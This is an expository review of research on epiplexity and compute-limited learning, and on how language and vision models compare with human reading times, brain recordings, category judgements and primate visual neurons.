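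Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern has little of either. The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers. A cryptographic generator can turn a secret key of 256 random bits into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited time could try every key, so for it the output contains only 256 bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any predictor limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly as much entropy as coin tosses and almost no epiplexity.

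### Estimating both from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks. Their simpler estimate uses prequential coding, which Yang and colleagues also used to measure the length of a model. If Zᵢ is the training example at step i, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on that example and P_M the final network, the estimated length is

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

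This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The table illustrates it with invented numbers for networks trained on a million tokens.

| Data | Loss per token during training | Estimated epiplexity | Entropy of a million new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | Stays at 1 bit | 0 | 1,000,000 bits |
| Repeating pattern | Falls from 1 to 0 bits within 1,000 tokens | At most 1,000 bits | 0 |
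| Partly predictable data | Falls steadily from 1 to 0.4 bits | 300,000 bits | 400,000 bits |

A network that keeps improving for a long time must be absorbing a lot of structure. The estimate of how much is only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that text given the second network's predictions. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simple estimate. The simple estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets the same way.

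For each compute budget, Finzi and colleagues choose the network size and number of training tokens that give the shortest total description. The budget covers both training and prediction on a test set of fixed size, which together take about 6ND + 2NM operations for N parameters, D training tokens and M test tokens.

They first applied this to three automata. Transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. For rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the loss fell quickly to its minimum, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. For rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss never improved, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in a list of eight bits, so the length of the generating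 program does not determine how much structure a limited predictor can find.

### A definition of emergence

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns that are hard to foresee from the rule behind them. Let Φ be one step of a system with n cells, and Φᵏ the result of k steps, where k can depend on n. Compare two predictors with time limits T₁ and T₂, where T₁ becomes negligible relative to T₂ as n grows. The system is emergent if, for some choice of limits and k,

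S_T₁(Φ(X) | X, n) − S_T₂(Φ(X) | X, n) = Θ(1),

S_T₁(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) − S_T₂(Φᵏ(X) | X, n, k) = ω(1).

The predictor already knows whatever follows the bar, here the starting state and the sizes. Θ(1) is a difference that stays within fixed bounds as n grows, and ω(1) is one that grows without limit. So both predictors need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the slower one needs more to predict many steps, and the difference keeps growing with the size of the system.

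The Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, is the standard example of emergence. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A fast predictor could apply these rules repeatedly. A slower one would have to learn about gliders, oscillators and other patterns, and more kinds of pattern would be worth learning on a larger board. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition of emergence. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the patterns.

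### The rule 54 experiment

Finzi and colleagues looked for the effect by training transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 64 steps of rule 54. Some models predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows at equal intervals, predicting each from the rows before it. The researchers call these models looped, although the models write out their intermediate results instead of running the same layers several times.

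Writing out intermediate rows increases the compute per prediction, because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, and every extra token allows another pass. Without those extra passes, even the deepest network here had only 32 layers for 64 steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a suitable transformer can simulate t steps of any Turing machine, an idealized model of a computer program, by writing a number of tokens proportional to t.

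The researchers varied the total compute budget and kept the test set at 100 million final-row tokens. As the budget grew, the direct model's total description length gradually fell and its epiplexity rose. The researchers think the model was learning to recognize more kinds of glider and more of their collisions.

The looped model did worse at first. Beyond a certain budget, it suddenly overtook the other model, and both its total description length and its epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because it had learned the exact rule and could apply it repeatedly. A predictor with enough compute to do this no longer needs to learn about gliders. Among the experiments on compute and abstraction, this is the clearest case of ample compute removing the need for higher-level concepts.

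Only models that wrote out every fourth row ever beat direct prediction. Models that wrote out every eighth row, or fewer rows than that, had no advantage. A cell depends on nine cells of the row four steps earlier, which have 512 possible combinations, but on 17 cells of the row eight steps earlier, which have 131,072. The longer jumps were probably still too hard for the extra rows to be worth writing out.

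The looped model's score includes the bits needed to correct its errors in all 16 rows, while the direct model's score includes only those for the last row. This may also explain why the looped model started out behind. The extra bits disappear once the looped model predicts every row correctly, which makes its improvement more abrupt.

The looped model also received more information during training, because it saw the correct intermediate rows. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), four-layer transformers failed to learn 15 to 25 steps of simple state machines when they trained only on the final state, but learned them easily when they also trained on the intermediate states. With further training, networks could solve the task without writing out the steps, in some cases with a single layer. Those networks had enough compute per prediction from the start but had failed to find the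 solution. Extra information cannot fully explain the rule 54 result, however, because the looped model also had it below the threshold and still did worse.

The experiment has two other limitations. Finzi and colleagues use each model's description length to infer what it learned, which is less direct than the tests that identified the rule for modular addition inside a network. They also used only one row length, but their definition of emergence requires a gap that keeps growing with system size.

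### Why more compute usually reveals more structure

Finzi and colleagues caution that cases like rule 54 are uncommon. For natural data and realistic amounts of compute, they expect a model with a larger budget to find more structure.

Exact simulation requires a rule the predictor can discover, a complete starting state and enough compute to run every step. The rule 54 data met all three conditions, but natural data usually fail at least one.

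A learner normally sees the results of a process and has to infer the rule from them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns about market crises from simulated price paths. If the model also received the simulator's code, the paths might contain almost no further structure for it to learn.

The starting state is often incomplete too. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid up to five cells of a 32-cell row and had transformers predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The compute needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would for a method that tries every combination of their values. Five hidden cells have 32 combinations, and 30 would have about a billion. Epiplexity also grew, because the model had to learn to infer the missing cells as well as apply the rule.

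Sometimes a predictor has too little information about a system's starting state, and no amount of compute can recover it. In the Lorenz equations, a simple model of a chaotic system, small differences grow by a factor of e in each unit of Lyapunov time, so a prediction loses about 43 bits of precision after 30 units. Finzi and colleagues gave a language model only 10 bits for each starting coordinate, and its loss was almost the same as without any starting state. The model still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and roughly how often it visits each part, which would remain useful to know even with a faster computer.

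In chess, the rules are known and the board is fully visible, but compute is limited. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but its running time would grow exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Similarly, a simulation of the laws of physics might in principle give a short description of photographs and text, but Finzi and colleagues think it would need more compute than any physically possible predictor could have.

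For text, they used the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate how epiplexity grows with compute. While compute is scarce, epiplexity is proportional to about the 0.19th power of the budget, so ten times as much compute reveals about 55% more structure. As compute increases without limit, epiplexity levels off at a value set by the amount of data. For a trillion tokens, their formula gives about 90 billion bits, roughly 3% of the total description length.

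These figures only partly support the researchers' expectation. The scaling law assumes that loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, which rules out in advance a sudden discovery like the one in rule 54. The estimates show what happens if current trends continue, but a model with a much larger budget might still find a simpler description of natural data.

### The shortest description and the most useful one

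Once a predictor has enough compute to simulate rule 54, the exact rule gives the shortest total description. But a list of gliders makes it easier to tell whether two of them will collide, and it explains the outcome in terms of objects and their paths. Which abstraction is more useful depends on the question and on how much compute is available to answer it. Two limited predictors may also choose different higher-level concepts, so the experiment does not settle whether such limits lead predictors to the same concepts.

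High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, which a program can work out by applying the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on the second format were better than those trained on the first at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

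Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied a score that approximates epiplexity and is easier to use in training. They constructed two representations with identical scores, but a simple classifier could separate two classes perfectly using one and could only guess using the other. The score measures only how widely information is spread across a representation, not what that information is.

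They also trained image networks to increase different scores. A representation designed to be predictable from partly hidden images reduced prediction error on new images by 83.5%, compared with 18.6% for one designed to spread its information widely. But a simple classifier using the more predictable representation recognized only 3.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 7.0% using the other. Both accuracies are very low, and the ranking might change with training beyond the ten epochs used. The constructed example does not depend on training, so it is the stronger evidence that equal amounts of measured structure can differ completely in usefulness.

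## Language models compared with human readers, brains and categories

Readers predict upcoming words, as language models do, and they slow down when a word is unexpected. Researchers can therefore compare a model's predictions with human ones by measuring how long people spend on each word. They also compare models with recordings of brain activity and with people's judgements about word meanings. These comparisons often give conflicting results about whether larger models are more human-like.

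### Surprisal and reading times

The surprisal of a word is

S(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text),

where P is the probability that a model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Researchers measure reading times mainly through self-paced reading, where people press a key to reveal each word, and eye tracking, where a camera records how long their eyes stay on each word. They then fit one regression that predicts these times from simple properties, such as word length and position in the sentence, and a second that also includes surprisal. The more the second regression improves on the first, the better the model's surprisal fits human reading. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) also includes word frequency in the first regression, because common words are easier both to read and to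 predict.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse for larger models. They compared five GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters and eight OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion. Models within each family shared training data and differed mainly in size. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories and 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In both families, surprisal from the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit worsened as the models got better at predicting the text.

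To find the cause, they looked for groups of words on which the error grew most as the models got better at predicting the next word. Names were one of the top two groups for every model family and both sets of reading times. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a high probability, so its surprisal is low. But people tend to read names slowly, perhaps because a name brings many associations to mind.

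Errors on names also distort the predictions for other words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people slow down by 40 milliseconds on a name and 15 on a conjunction. If a small model gives these words 8 and 3 bits, a delay of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. If a larger model gives them 4 and 3 bits, no single delay per bit fits both. The best fit, 8.2 milliseconds per bit, predicts about 33 milliseconds for the name, which is too short, and 25 for the conjunction, which is too long. In real data, Oh and Schuler found that regressions based on larger models likewise underestimated the times for names and overestimated those for words such as conjunctions.

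### Rare words and the amount of training data

Names are often rare, and Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* that rarity accounts for much of the effect. They took four sets of reading times and divided the words in each into five groups by frequency. In every set, as models got better at predicting words, their error in estimating reading times rose most steeply for the rarest fifth of words.

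They also followed eight Pythia models through training, all on the same text in the same order. The models learned to predict common words first, and for the first 1,000 steps their size made little difference. Later they learned rare words, and the larger models learned them better. Learning rare words at first improved the predicted reading times for those words, but the errors grew again as training continued.

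A companion study of the same model family, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023), found that most models fitted reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens. At that point, models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters did not differ consistently. After 300 billion tokens, larger models always fitted worse. Oh and Schuler conclude that the amount of training data is mainly responsible. But the models saw almost all of the text only once, so the number of distinct tokens grew with the number of training steps. The experiment therefore does not show whether many more steps on the same 2 billion tokens would have had a similar effect.

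A model can also be too small. Among even smaller models, the fit improved with size up to a network with two layers and vectors of 192 numbers, then declined.

To see how larger models predict rare words, Oh and colleagues limited the preceding text to 49, 24 or 9 tokens. This raised the surprisal of rare words most for the larger models, so the larger models rely more on distant words. But even with nine tokens, they predicted rare words better than the smaller models did.

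*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation, that reading times depend mostly on simple statistics of short word sequences. If so, a large model's more complicated predictions would fit worse even for words that are not especially rare. In *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), which used sentences written to vary the distance between a subject and its verb, larger models did not match the slowdown at the verb any better, and the largest did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same families. Rare words may therefore be only part of the explanation.

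### More memory than a human reader

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch to three advantages that models have over people: more training data, stronger long-term memory and stronger short-term memory. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Some language models train on 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many.

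Their example of long-term memory is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A model that has stored this fact can easily predict the last word, but many readers never learned it or have forgotten it. Knowing the fact would also help with new texts about Elvis, so it would not count as memorization under the definition used for random strings and telephone numbers. A model can therefore become less like a human reader by acquiring knowledge that generalizes, as well as by storing passages word for word.

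Transformers have better short-term memory than people because they have direct access to every earlier word in the context, and these words do not fade with time. When a passage repeats, models can give the repeated words a probability close to 1, whereas people predict them much less accurately. Models also underestimate how much people struggle with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb. This may be because models can keep several interpretations available at once. In several studies, models predicted reading times better when researchers limited or weakened the models' access to earlier words, which supports this part of the argument.

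Oh and Linzen propose training models on amounts of text closer to human experience and making earlier words harder to retrieve. They suggest trying recurrent networks, which compress everything they have read into a vector of fixed size. Another proposal is to change the training objective so that a model gets some credit for words close in meaning to the right one. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born may still expect a city, and a model trained this way would similarly spread its probability over many cities.

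They call the existing evidence preliminary because most reading experiments used ordinary texts and did not test what each reader knew. They recommend measuring how fast people read factual sentences and then asking those readers whether they knew the facts. Less training data alone may not solve the problem, because the Pythia models fitted reading times best after 2 billion tokens, still far more language than a 12-year-old has encountered.

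### Larger models and brain recordings

Comparisons with the brain usually use a model's internal activity instead of its predictions. For each word, a layer of the model produces a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen to a text, give the same text to the model, and fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the vectors. The alignment score is the correlation between predicted and actual recordings on text not used to fit the regression.

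On this measure, larger models often do better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In one of them, alignment grew with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and found that similarity to brain activity increased with both parameter count and the amount of training data.

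In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models that differed only in size, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. Alignment between the models and the brain recordings rose with model size but levelled off among the largest models. In larger models, the order of the layers also matched the timing of brain responses more closely, with early layers corresponding to early responses and deeper layers to later ones.

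In a separate model of fixed size, increasing the preceding text from one word to 1,000 improved alignment, although the gains slowed after about 50 words. Limiting a model's context, by contrast, improved its fit to reading times.

### Do longer vectors explain the gain?

Larger models produce longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to fit with. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) repeated the comparison with untrained models to test whether vector length explains the larger models' advantage. An untrained network has random weights and has not learned anything about language, but its vectors still depend on the words it receives. Some combination of thousands of these numbers may track simple properties of the text, such as a word's position in its sentence.

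The comparison used two sets of brain recordings and three of reading times. The Pythia models' vectors ranged from 512 to 5,120 numbers. In one of the brain experiments, the regression for each person was fitted to only about 308 sentences, far fewer than the number of coefficients it had for the largest models. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models predicted the human data better than smaller untrained ones, which cannot be due to learning.

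Lin and colleagues then measured the benefit of training by subtracting each untrained model's score from that of its trained version. This benefit shrank significantly with model size in 14 of 20 tests, which covered the five datasets at four network depths. On three datasets, including both sets of brain recordings, it fell to about zero at a few billion parameters. The pattern held when they used ridge regression to limit overfitting.

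This control raises serious doubts about comparisons that use every number in the vector. It applies less directly to the MEG study, because Raugel and colleagues reduced every model's activity to 50 numbers and predicted these from the brain recordings, so every model had the same number of predictors. Untrained models also showed very little alignment in that study. Lin and colleagues report that AlKhamissi and others, who selected the same number of units from each model, found no trend with size.

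The three approaches found a decline, a rise and no change. They used different brain recordings and methods, so it is hard to say which is right, but none of the results suggests that models keep becoming much more brain-like beyond a few billion parameters.

### Agreement on what words mean

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), twenty people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from spoken Mandarin stories on ten dimensions, such as how strongly each word relates to space, movement, causality or social life. The researchers ranked the models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

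Higher-ranked models agreed more closely with people on eight of the ten dimensions. The exceptions were emotion and animacy (how much a word relates to living things), possibly because people learn about feelings and living things partly through their bodies and their interactions with others, while these models learn mostly from text.

The study cannot isolate the effect of size. The developer of the GPT models has not published their parameter counts, so the ranking relies on outside estimates, and the models also differ in their training. Hong and colleagues treat the ranking as a rough measure of capability.

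They also tested whether the ratings could explain how the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller. The models' ratings explained this about as well as human ratings did, but the individual dimensions contributed differently. On this measure, agreement with the human pattern increased with model rank for every dimension except emotion and causality. Emotion was the only dimension that did not improve on either measure.

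### Compact categories and human categories

If compact representations were always human-like, the categories people use should be the most compact ones. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* by comparing the vectors of more than 40 language models with human judgements from psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments had judged how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture.

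They first sorted the items into clusters with k-means, a method that groups items whose vectors are close together. The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories. Each model's best layer typically scored about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models about 100 times larger.

The models agreed much less with people about which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In most models, the similarity between an item's vector and the vector for its category name had a correlation below 0.2 with human typicality ratings.

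To compare compactness, Shani and colleagues gave every way of grouping the items a score,

L = complexity + β × distortion,

where lower is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. If eight items form a single category, this is 0 bits. Two categories of four give 1 bit, and eight separate categories give 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. The researchers set β to 1.

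The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models favour efficient compression, while people keep less compact categories that preserve more meaning and support flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models, however, because k-means chooses clusters to make the distortion small. Suppose that a model's vectors place a robin, a sparrow, a penguin and a seal on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. With two clusters, k-means groups the penguin with the seal, which gives a distortion of 0.25 and a complexity of 1 bit. People group the penguin with the other birds, which gives a distortion of 3.5 and a complexity of 0.81 bits. Adding distortion and complexity gives 1.25 for k-means and 4.31 for people, where lower is better, but the human grouping scores worse only because the distances come from the model. If people consider penguins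 much closer to robins than to seals, their grouping could be just as efficient when measured with their own distances. The result therefore does not establish that human concepts are less compact in general.

The k-means result shows that a grouping can be more compact by a reasonable measure and still be less human-like. The weak agreement on typicality supports the same conclusion without relying on k-means. Two systems can largely agree on which animals are birds but differ on how typical each bird is.

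### Why the measures disagree

Surprisal reduces a model's response to one number per word. If the model has learned something the reader hasn't, that number becomes too low to match the reader's expectations, and the regression cannot recover what the model would have predicted without that knowledge. A comparison based on vectors is less affected, because the regression can give little weight to the parts that encode obscure facts. A larger model's surprisal can therefore predict reading times less well, even though its vectors contain more of the information that predicts brain activity.

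How well a model's word probabilities match human reading also depends on which layer they come from. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated probabilities from the middle layers of 30 models and found that these fitted reading times better than the final output did, so some of the mismatch may arise only in the last layers. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) criticizes this evidence because the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that earlier layers fitted fast responses such as eye movements better, while deeper layers fitted slower ones, including a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word.

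Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found that the language model layers that best predicted brain activity lay 40 to 70% of the way through the network, although next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Layers predicted brain activity better when they had a higher intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. For functional MRI, next-word prediction explained nothing further once they accounted for intrinsic dimension. The most brain-like layers were therefore among the least compressed, which is another reason not to assume that compact representations are more human-like.

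Finally, the measures respond differently to the amount of training data, as the table shows.

| Human data | Language model | Agreement during training |
|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | GPT-2 | Close to its maximum with 100 million words |
| Reading times | Pythia | Highest at about 2 billion tokens, then declines |
| Category boundaries | OLMo-7B | Near zero at 4 billion tokens, about 0.45 at 450 billion, then rises slowly |

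The brain result is from a study that López-Cardona and colleagues review, and the category result is from Shani and colleagues. The three models differ in design and training text, so the exact amounts cannot be compared directly. But if a single model followed all three patterns, the training that taught it human category boundaries would also make its predictions less like those of a human reader.

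## Vision models compared with primate vision

Researchers can compare vision models with recordings from individual neurons as well as with brain scans. Many of these recordings come from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Electrodes measure how strongly neurons there respond while a monkey looks at a set of images.

As with language models, the score comes from a regression, which here predicts each neuron's response from the activity of one layer. Researchers divide the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest value that noise in the recordings allows, repeat this for every layer and keep the best score. The public benchmark Brain-Score ranks networks this way.

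### More accurate networks and IT neurons

In the 2010s, networks that recognized objects better also predicted IT neurons better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that this is no longer true. On Brain-Score, neural fit rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses. Beyond that point, the best fit achieved at each level of accuracy fell as accuracy rose.

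They found a similar reversal in hundreds of networks from a public library. They took human-level accuracy from an earlier test in which five people labelled most of the ImageNet validation photographs. They found that 111 of the networks (30%) performed at human level, and four, all from the EVA family, did better than people. One of these four, EVA-02 (2023), fitted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

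The neural recordings cover thousands of image patches but only 28 scenes. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, an earlier comparison of 135 networks. Two monkeys each looked at many different points in 14 photographs while electrodes recorded 95 neurons in areas that respond strongly to faces. The Brain-Score data, which show the same trend, come from far more images.

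A falling frontier is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the frontier consists of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and neural fit, then by definition fit falls as accuracy rises beyond that of the best-fitting model. The equal fit scores of EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 are easier to interpret, because they show that a large gain in accuracy can come with no gain in fit.

A more serious weakness here is that the study does not show that compute caused the decline. Linsley and colleagues divided the networks at the turning point and estimated how much each design choice contributed to differences in fit. Among the less accurate networks, ImageNet accuracy and training set size mattered. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they tested explained the differences, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the diversity of the training data. The analysis does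 not rule out compute as a cause either, because networks from a public library differ in many ways at once, and the effects of these differences can cancel out.

### Where people look for evidence

Linsley and colleagues suggest that accurate networks fit neurons less well because these networks use different parts of an image than people do. Their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game described in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018). A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognizing the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the proportion of players who marked it.

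The game produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players mostly marked animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the spade of a shovel.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with 84 networks. For each network, they calculated how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output, then correlated the ranking of pixels with the human one. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet121 came closest to people, at 38%. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its match with people was only 22%, the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. Some networks responded to backgrounds and watermarks, which can act as shortcut features.

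The scores look less impressive next to a simple baseline, the average of all ClickMe maps. This average ignores what is in the photograph, but because players tend to click near the centre, it matched people at least as well as half of the networks did. The method may also exaggerate the mismatch, because a network's map measures its sensitivity to tiny changes in the image, while a player marks what someone would need to see.

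### Networks whose errors become more human

Networks can use different parts of an image and still make similar mistakes. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that error patterns have become more human-like as accuracy has improved. The usual measure is error consistency,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of images that a person and a network both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

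*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses the problem that this measure depends on how accurate the person and the network are. Suppose a person gets 80% of a set of distorted images right. A network that also gets 80% right can reach a κ of 1. If the network gets 95% right, e is 0.77 and p can be at most 0.85, so κ cannot exceed 0.35. A network much more accurate than people must therefore score lower, even if it fails only on images that people also find hard.

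In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted photographs by how difficult people found them. Networks trained on images with text matched human errors most consistently, but no network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. The two main designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers, swapped places in the ranking between moderate and severe distortions.

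### Training hundreds of networks to isolate scale

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested the effect of scale more directly by training over 600 networks. They varied the number of parameters and the amount of training data, from one photograph per category to the full datasets. They measured how well each network predicted the activity of neurons in four visual areas of the monkey brain, including IT, and how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates.

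With training compute C in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted scores are

behaviour: 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06,

neurons: 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16.

The table shows what these formulas give.

| Training compute (operations) | Match with behaviour | Match with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The match with neurons levels off but does not fall, while the match with behaviour keeps improving slowly. By the same formula, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, so the eventual perfect match it implies is a distant extrapolation.

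Adding data helped more than adding parameters. For the best average score across neurons and behaviour, a tenfold increase in compute should go towards about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters. Most of the networks trained for 100 epochs, so more samples generally meant more distinct photographs rather than more repetition of the same ones.

This experiment is better evidence about compute than a comparison of existing networks. But Gokce and Schrimpf trained mainly on ImageNet and EcoSet, which each have over a million photographs. If fit declines only in networks trained on far larger collections, they could have missed the decline.

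### Larger networks and human brain scans

Comparisons with human brain scans are more favourable to scale. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. Four versions had 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters and trained on the same 1.7 billion images for the same number of steps. The average correlation between predicted and measured functional MRI activity rose from 0.096 for the smallest to 0.107 for the largest.

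This is a small gain for about 50 times as many parameters, and it was greatest in higher-level brain regions. Some of the gain may come from longer vectors, because the regression used each network's full vectors. Lin and colleagues found this effect in language models. Training had a much larger effect than size. In a separate test, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards.

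Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 existing vision models with human brain scans. They measured whether each network and the brain treated the same images as similar, rather than fitting a regression. More accurate networks tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.53, so accuracy accounted for about 28% of the variation in how well networks matched the brain.

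Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* that more accurate networks resembled each other and the brain more closely. They reduced each network's vectors to 300 numbers apiece before comparing them, so vector length cannot explain the result. Most of their analysis used networks from the ConvNeXt family, which share a basic design.

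However, networks can become more similar to each other without becoming more similar to people. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared how people and 69 networks estimate distances in photographs. The most accurate networks made similar errors to each other, but their errors differed from those people made.

### Fewer dimensions in larger networks

Yu and colleagues link these results to local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which similar images differ inside a network. Let Tⱼ be the distance from one image's vector to its jth nearest neighbour. The estimate for a neighbourhood of K images is

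m = 1 / average of ln(T_K / Tⱼ),

with the average taken over j from 1 to K − 1. To see why this works, suppose that the vectors are spread evenly over a surface with d dimensions. The number of neighbours within a given distance then grows as the dth power of that distance, so Tⱼ is proportional to j^(1/d). Each logarithm equals ln(K/j)/d. For large K, the average of ln(K/j) is close to 1, so m is close to d.

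Larger networks and those trained on larger datasets had a lower local dimension. The correlation between dimension and the logarithm of the number of parameters was −0.76. Networks with a lower dimension were more accurate and matched the brain more closely. The link weakened when Yu and colleagues measured dimension over larger neighbourhoods.

In vision models, more compute and data seem to make representations both more compact and more brain-like. But local dimension measures only one kind of compactness and does not count the bits needed to describe a network. Yu and colleagues also did not vary dimension while holding size and accuracy fixed, so a lower dimension may be a by-product of better training. In language models, Cheng and colleagues found the opposite association, with higher-dimensional layers predicting brain activity better. Both findings can be correct, because Cheng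 and colleagues compared layers within a model, while Yu and colleagues compared different models.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their networks and in their brain data.

| Study | Networks | Brain data | Neural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of existing models | Monkey IT neurons | Rises with accuracy, then falls along the frontier |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600, trained for the study | Neurons in four monkey areas | Rises with compute, then levels off |
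| Raugel and colleagues | One family, trained for the study | Human functional MRI and MEG | Rises with size |
| Shen and colleagues | 594 existing models | Human functional MRI | Rises with accuracy |
| Yu and colleagues | Existing models, mostly one family | Human functional MRI | Rises with accuracy, size and data |

Functional MRI averages over many neurons, so it may miss differences that electrodes detect. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) found that, in higher visual areas, models ranked differently against human scans than against monkey recordings, although the people and the monkeys also saw different images. Larger models do not always match brain scans better. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3,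 scored 0.10, while two smaller versions scored 0.15.

The choice of layer can also change the result. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) matched brain signals to networks to identify what a person was seeing. Larger networks gave a consistent advantage when the researchers used the best layer, but not when they used the last one. The choice of layer cannot explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues report, since they also used the best layer.

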